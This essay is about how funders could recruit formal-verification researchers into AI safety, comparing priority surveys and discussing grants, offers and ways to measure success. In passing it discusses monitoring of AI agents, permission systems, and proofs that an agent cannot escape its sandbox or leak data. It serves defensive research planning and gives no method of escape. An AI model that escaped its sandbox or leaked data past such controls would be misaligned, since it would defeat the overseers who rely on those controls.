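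Verification experts' advantage may not last. In less than two years, finding proofs went from needing an expert to manage it to being largely automatic, and AI could improve as quickly at spotting gaps in specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks for writing specifications, partly to speed up the automation of that work. Some of the remaining work may not need a verification researcher. In the hospital example, an AI could learn to ask a doctor which patient should go first.

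An experiment could measure how much expertise still adds. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) combined a survey with an experiment in which people translated mathematical problems into Lean. The researchers analysed accuracy and experience, studied videos of participants at work, and asked them where they would not want AI tools. A similar experiment could give software specifications with deliberate gaps, like those in the sorting example, to verification researchers, ordinary programmers with AI help, and AI systems alone. If the verification researchers found many more of the gaps, recruiting them for this work would still be worthwhile.

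## What should recruiters offer these researchers?

In late 2026 a verification researcher can stay at a university, join a start-up or earn at least $250,000 a year at a trading firm. AI safety funders will rarely outbid trading firms, so they have to compete by offering more important problems and making the move less risky.

### Which problems matter most?

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked people from industry, government and civil society what would do most to secure AI systems. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Here the term means mechanisms that provably prevent a specific dangerous action, such as an AI sending out data without permission.

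Fourteen people at a workshop, half of them from industry, rated each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If three of the fourteen give a project a 5 and the other eleven give it a 3, it scores (3 × 100 + 11 × 1) / 14, or about 22, while a project that everyone rates 4 scores only 10. A high rank therefore shows that some participants consider the work vital, though most may not.

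Gekker and colleagues also ranked the projects by

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Seven other experts estimated the effort. The +1 stands for the new project, so if four groups already work on something, a fifth gets credit for a fifth of the value. Verification isn't among the ten areas that offer the most value for the effort. The top area is a collection of security guides and training materials. It scored under 9 for importance, while verification scored at least 33, but it would be much easier to set up. This ranking is a poor guide for a recruiter because it ignores who would do the work. A compiler expert has no special advantage in collecting training materials, but might find a proof about data leaks much easier than the seven experts assumed.

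Verification researchers could also contribute to permission systems for AI agents, which ranked third, and to AI that writes more secure code, which ranked fifth. The argument for better permission systems is that people can't review everything an agent does, and a second AI that checks the first may miss the same problems. The software therefore has to enforce the rules itself, as the information-flow systems described earlier do.

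One of the paper's authors co-founded a start-up that monitors AI agents and could profit from interest in verification. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, told its independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to look for bias. The workshop participants chose the ranking, so the conflict matters more for the paper's arguments than for the ninth-place ranking.

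O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to take part in *Expert Survey*, and 53 did. Most of those invited had written important papers in the survey's 105 areas of technical research. Respondents rated the areas they knew on how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a score out of 25. Six of the top ten areas were about better ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Overseeing and monitoring language-model agents came fourth, with 19.7.

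Each of these scores depends on very few people. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from three people. The answers date from the winter of 2024–25, before AI could write long proofs by itself. Respondents thought that access control and some other kinds of security engineering were very important but needed more than $10 million and two years. AI-written proofs may have reduced the money and time needed for the parts that are ordinary software.

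About 80 people attended the NSF workshop on safe AI in February 2025. Most of those with grants from the NSF programme had started in control theory, formal methods or the study of systems that combine software with machinery. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), recommends work on languages for specifications that depend on context, monitors that check a system while it runs, networks that include symbolic reasoning, and benchmarks for agents that use tools. It doesn't rank these areas. The participants acknowledged that verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. They also worried that a system designed for an exaggerated worst case could become so cautious that it was less safe.

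| | Who answered | What they considered | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | 14 people from industry, government and civil society | AI security, including policy | A national strategy to deter attacks on AI; verification came ninth |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers, each on areas they knew | Technical research only | Forecasting and testing dangerous capabilities |
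| *Science of Safe AI* | About 80 people, mostly academics | A programme of academic research | Specifications, monitoring, analysis and defences against attacks |

Much of the disagreement comes from who answered. The workshop with government officials put a national strategy first, but O'Brien and colleagues' respondents didn't have that option. Those respondents rated their own areas, which people probably tend to favor. The NSF group included many verification researchers, so its report unsurprisingly emphasizes verification. All three groups thought that agents need work, whether on permissions, monitoring or the safe use of tools. Verification skills have also transferred best to this area, so a recruiter who can advertise only one problem should probably choose it from here.

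Recruiters could also offer work on the software that runs AI models. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure it. ARIA is already paying a team to try, in a project called Keystone.

### A problem someone can start on

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), by a researcher on Keystone, describes the target as the software that takes users' requests, runs them through a language model and returns the answers. Requests from several customers may share one chip. An attacker might make the service unavailable to everyone, or one customer's data might reach another. The requirement that customers stay separate could be written like this:

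*If two runs differ only in what customer B sends, customer A has the same chance of receiving each possible answer.*

This is noninterference again, the property that Garby and colleagues proved for programs that call language models. A specialist in operating systems or language-based security could start on it as soon as the grant arrives, whereas a request to "make language models safe" would give them nowhere to start. They would soon find that the sentence needs refining, for example because a flood of requests from B may legitimately delay A's answer, but they are good at that kind of work.

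Recruiters may struggle to find such sentences for existing software. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* points out that much of what a program is supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, and that even the people who run it may not know. In the comments, Adam Chlipala doubts that this will matter in the long run. If engineers want new control software for a nuclear plant whose designers have retired, Chlipala expects AI to redesign the whole plant around the simpler specification that it should produce electricity safely, though that isn't much help to someone who has to protect today's plants.

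Another commenter suggests choosing a boundary where the specification is short. Nobody can write a full specification of Linux, but it's easy to state that no program inside a sandbox can write to a file outside it. To avoid favouring problems merely because they're easy to specify, a recruiter could start from a harm, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox, and ask which short property would have prevented it. If nobody can think of one, the recruiter can pay a researcher to look for a few months, and should accept that there may not be one.

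A funder can also provide contacts. The call for proposals in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offers applicants help choosing targets, as well as introductions to people who run critical infrastructure and know what a specification has to cover. Few academics could arrange these introductions alone, and a salary offer from a trading firm doesn't include them. In return for this help, applicants need a convincing plan for getting the verified system into use.

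Even a good list of problems will attract some people who want to continue their previous work. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* advises against paying for new decidable logics or better model checkers for existing languages, since AI will make it less important for proof tools to be fully automatic. Many verification researchers would happily propose these projects, so a funder who follows the advice will get fewer applications, but also less old work presented as AI safety.

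### A partner, papers and time

The NSF participants considered close collaboration between verification and machine-learning researchers a promising way forward. With a partner who already trains and tests models, the recruit can do useful work in the first month instead of after a year of study. The partner can tell a real effect from one caused by a change in the prompt, and the recruit can ask which cases the experiment missed. The collaboration will last only if both gain from it. A machine-learning researcher who just runs experiments for someone else's theorem will soon move to other work, so the grant should pay both researchers and let each lead a part.

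These researchers also need somewhere to meet collaborators. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* proposes a school where verification researchers, from doctoral students to professors, would learn about AI alignment, what current models can do and how to build agents. Machine-learning researchers could teach there and find collaborators too.

Recruits who want an academic career need publications that colleagues in their own field respect. A proof about agents in a new programming language can lead to one, as can a type system that stops an agent from leaking secrets. Other useful work, such as writing a specification that a company adopts or spending a month showing that an idea fails, may not lead to a paper. Funders should say in advance that such work counts towards renewing a grant. Otherwise recruits have a strong reason to choose the problems most likely to yield a theorem.

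Time is hardest to arrange for the people a funder would most like to have. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* considers who could lead a large philanthropic programme in formal methods:

- The most senior researchers would be nearly impossible to hire quickly. Many are sceptical of AI, and some fear for their reputation if the work turns out to be shoddy.
- Successful younger professors would be the best choice, but they can't simply take leave, and many of them are sceptical too.
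- New professors would have to leave a post that could become permanent.
- Doctoral students lack experience and contacts.

The post suggests asking people what it would take for them to say yes, and winning over their tenure committees with generous donations. Paying a university to cover a recruit's teaching would be reasonable, but a donation that looked like payment for a promotion could damage the recruit's reputation, which is one of their worries.

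A part-time offer avoids some of these problems. The post lists Moshe Vardi of Rice University among the senior people who would be almost impossible to hire, yet he gave an invited talk at the NSF workshop on verifying systems with learned components. Someone who won't leave a professorship may still give a day, a sabbatical or a fifth of their time. Three years of half-time work costs the same in salary as 18 months of full-time work, and it gives the recruit twice as long to find out whether the subject suits them. However, half-time recruits will have to split their attention between the new work and their old projects and students.

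### Should recruiters make the first approach?

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety has few good routes for mid-career professionals. Most fellowships suit beginners. An established professional would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no guarantee of work afterwards.

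The proposed alternative is to choose people by their record, invite them to a short workshop, give grants to those who want to change career, and then match them with co-founders or employers. The model for the workshop is Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers picked guests from competition results, sent them some reading and held two days of talks. They are now helping interested guests with applications. For verification researchers, the equivalent would be to invite people who wrote a particular proof or maintain a widely used tool. This would reach people who never read AI safety forums and would not think of applying.

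The post estimates that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. A sceptical commenter thought this might work for someone in operations, who can learn the rest on the job. A researcher who will choose their own problems probably needs more. The commenter also defended some of the obstacles because people who overcome them are more likely to be committed, though family responsibilities can stop committed people too.

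How much commitment matters depends on the job. If a researcher agrees to prove that a sandbox has no way out, a funder can check the proof without knowing how the researcher feels about AI risk. Commitment matters more if the work later stops being useful, since the fourth premise of the recruitment argument holds only if people move to a different safety problem. A funder could therefore approach a wide range of researchers for a first project, then look at how they chose and changed their problems before offering a second.

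The commenter also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. Verification researchers could do something similar by making every problem look like a missing specification. Workshop organisers can guard against this by inviting critics such as Hatfield-Dodds to speak. The forum post advises organisers to skip the field's internal disputes so that newcomers leave motivated. That advice seems wrong for verification researchers, who look for counterexamples for a living and will find the objections within a week.

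### Funding that lasts

Recruiters compete mainly with companies for these researchers. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists Clark Barrett among the key people at &Truth, the start-up that Ilya Sergey co-founded. Barrett is a leading expert on SMT solvers and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, so even the agenda's founders have other options. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) described qualified specialists as scarce and expected AI to help fill the gap. Until it does, a recruit who is unsure of next year's salary can easily find another job.

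A professor also can't responsibly promise a doctoral student several years of work on an 18-month grant, so the student will get a thesis topic that doesn't depend on the money. A funder can reduce this problem by deciding on renewal a year before the grant ends, or by guaranteeing students' salaries even if the main project stops.

Chlipala argues that university groups deserve more of this money, and would bet that single American research groups produce more people very well trained for this work than all AI safety fellowships together. Unstable US funding, Chlipala adds, gives new funders an opportunity. This advice isn't neutral, because Chlipala runs such a group and invites funders to get in touch, and Chlipala gives no numbers to support the bet. Still, a professor who changes research direction can bring several students along, which a fellowship for individuals doesn't do.

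### How much should recruiters promise?

Verification researchers know better than most people how little a proof may cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is formally verified. Such systems still have bugs, and people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. An expert who reads that proof will make AI safe will ask which property would be proved, for which model of the machine and under which assumptions. A recruiter who can't answer will lose them, and perhaps the colleagues they talk to. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but senior people fear shoddy research, which suggests that it does.

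Recruiters also have good reason to make ambitious claims. Chlipala writes in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* that proof may be "the most potent protection against misbehavior by superintelligent systems". That possibility gives researchers a reason to work on AI that they don't have for verifying another compiler. Ambition also affects what people attempt. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes AI that people could trust in areas where they now have to supervise every step. If funders had promised only what the tools could already do, they would have planned for proofs that take years, and progress in AI would have overtaken those plans.

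The two needs are compatible if the recruiter is ambitious about the goal and exact about the theorem. Anthropic opened its account of the 123 libraries by saying that people need ways to prove code free of bugs. The theorems only rule out crashes in certain test programs, and Anthropic has a section on the limitations. An expert can admire this result and see what is missing. An advertisement could do the same in three sentences:

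*We want companies to be able to run an AI agent they don't trust. In this project you would prove that nothing the model outputs can make the sandbox write to an outside file. The proof will assume that the processor works as documented, and it won't cover timing leaks.*

The last sentence may attract more good applicants than it puts off, because a specialist in timing leaks could see their next project in it.

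### How could a funder measure success?

A funder could start by comparing each recruit's research topics before and after the grant. Judges could read paper abstracts without names or dates, or software could measure how similar the papers are. Software can easily count relabelled work as a change of topic, and it can also miss real change. For example, Hill and colleagues' pivot measure would barely register the change if a recruit now proves things about agents but still cites the same programming-languages journals. Publications are also slow to appear. In a comment on *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse*, Chlipala reported already devoting most research time to projects related to AI safety, though there is little sign of this on Chlipala's home page.

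The field is also moving towards AI, so some recruits would have changed topic anyway. Funders can estimate this effect by comparing the researchers they fund with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Suppose 13 of 22 funded researchers move to safety problems, and so do 10 of 22 who narrowly missed out. The grants then seem to account for only three of the 13 moves. Even that is uncertain, because with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more nearly half the time. Several funders would have to pool their data to get a clear answer.

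Recruits can also say what they would have done without the money, which the formula for counterfactual value requires. ARIA asked its applicants something similar. But applicants know which answer will help their application, and grateful recruits may later exaggerate the funder's influence, so someone outside the funder should ask again after the last payment and keep the answers confidential. The interviewer could ask recruits how likely they were, as a percentage, to have done the same work anyway, and what they would most likely have done otherwise. Rejected applicants can report what they actually did, which helps check how accurate such guesses are.

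Work outside the provable safety agenda would show whether recruits can apply their skills elsewhere and whether they will switch when another problem matters more. To measure it, a funder could count papers, monitors in use at AI companies, tests that found a real failure, and specifications that other groups adopted. The count depends on which work the funder treats as part of the agenda. When ARIA turned from world models to cybersecurity, verifying an operating system moved from the edge of its programme to the centre, so a researcher could drop out of the count without changing what they worked on. The funder should therefore write down the boundary before awarding the grants. A recruit may still have a good reason to stay inside the agenda, such as a project on certifying agents that is going well.

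Retention after two years is the easiest to measure, but counting from the end of the grant is a harder and fairer test than counting from the start. Two years after an 18-month grant begins, the money has been gone for only six months, and the recruit may still be finishing the last paper. The funder should also leave out people who were already in AI safety. If 12 of 20 grantees still work on safety, retention appears to be 60 percent. If five of those 12 worked on it before the grant, only seven of the 15 newcomers have stayed, or 47 percent.

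To judge whether the grants worked, somebody has to look at what each researcher is working on, which for 20 people would take a few days. The number who stay is a poor measure, because someone who leaves to build an AI company's sandbox may do more for safety there than they did on the grant, and some who stay will have found a funder who asks for less.
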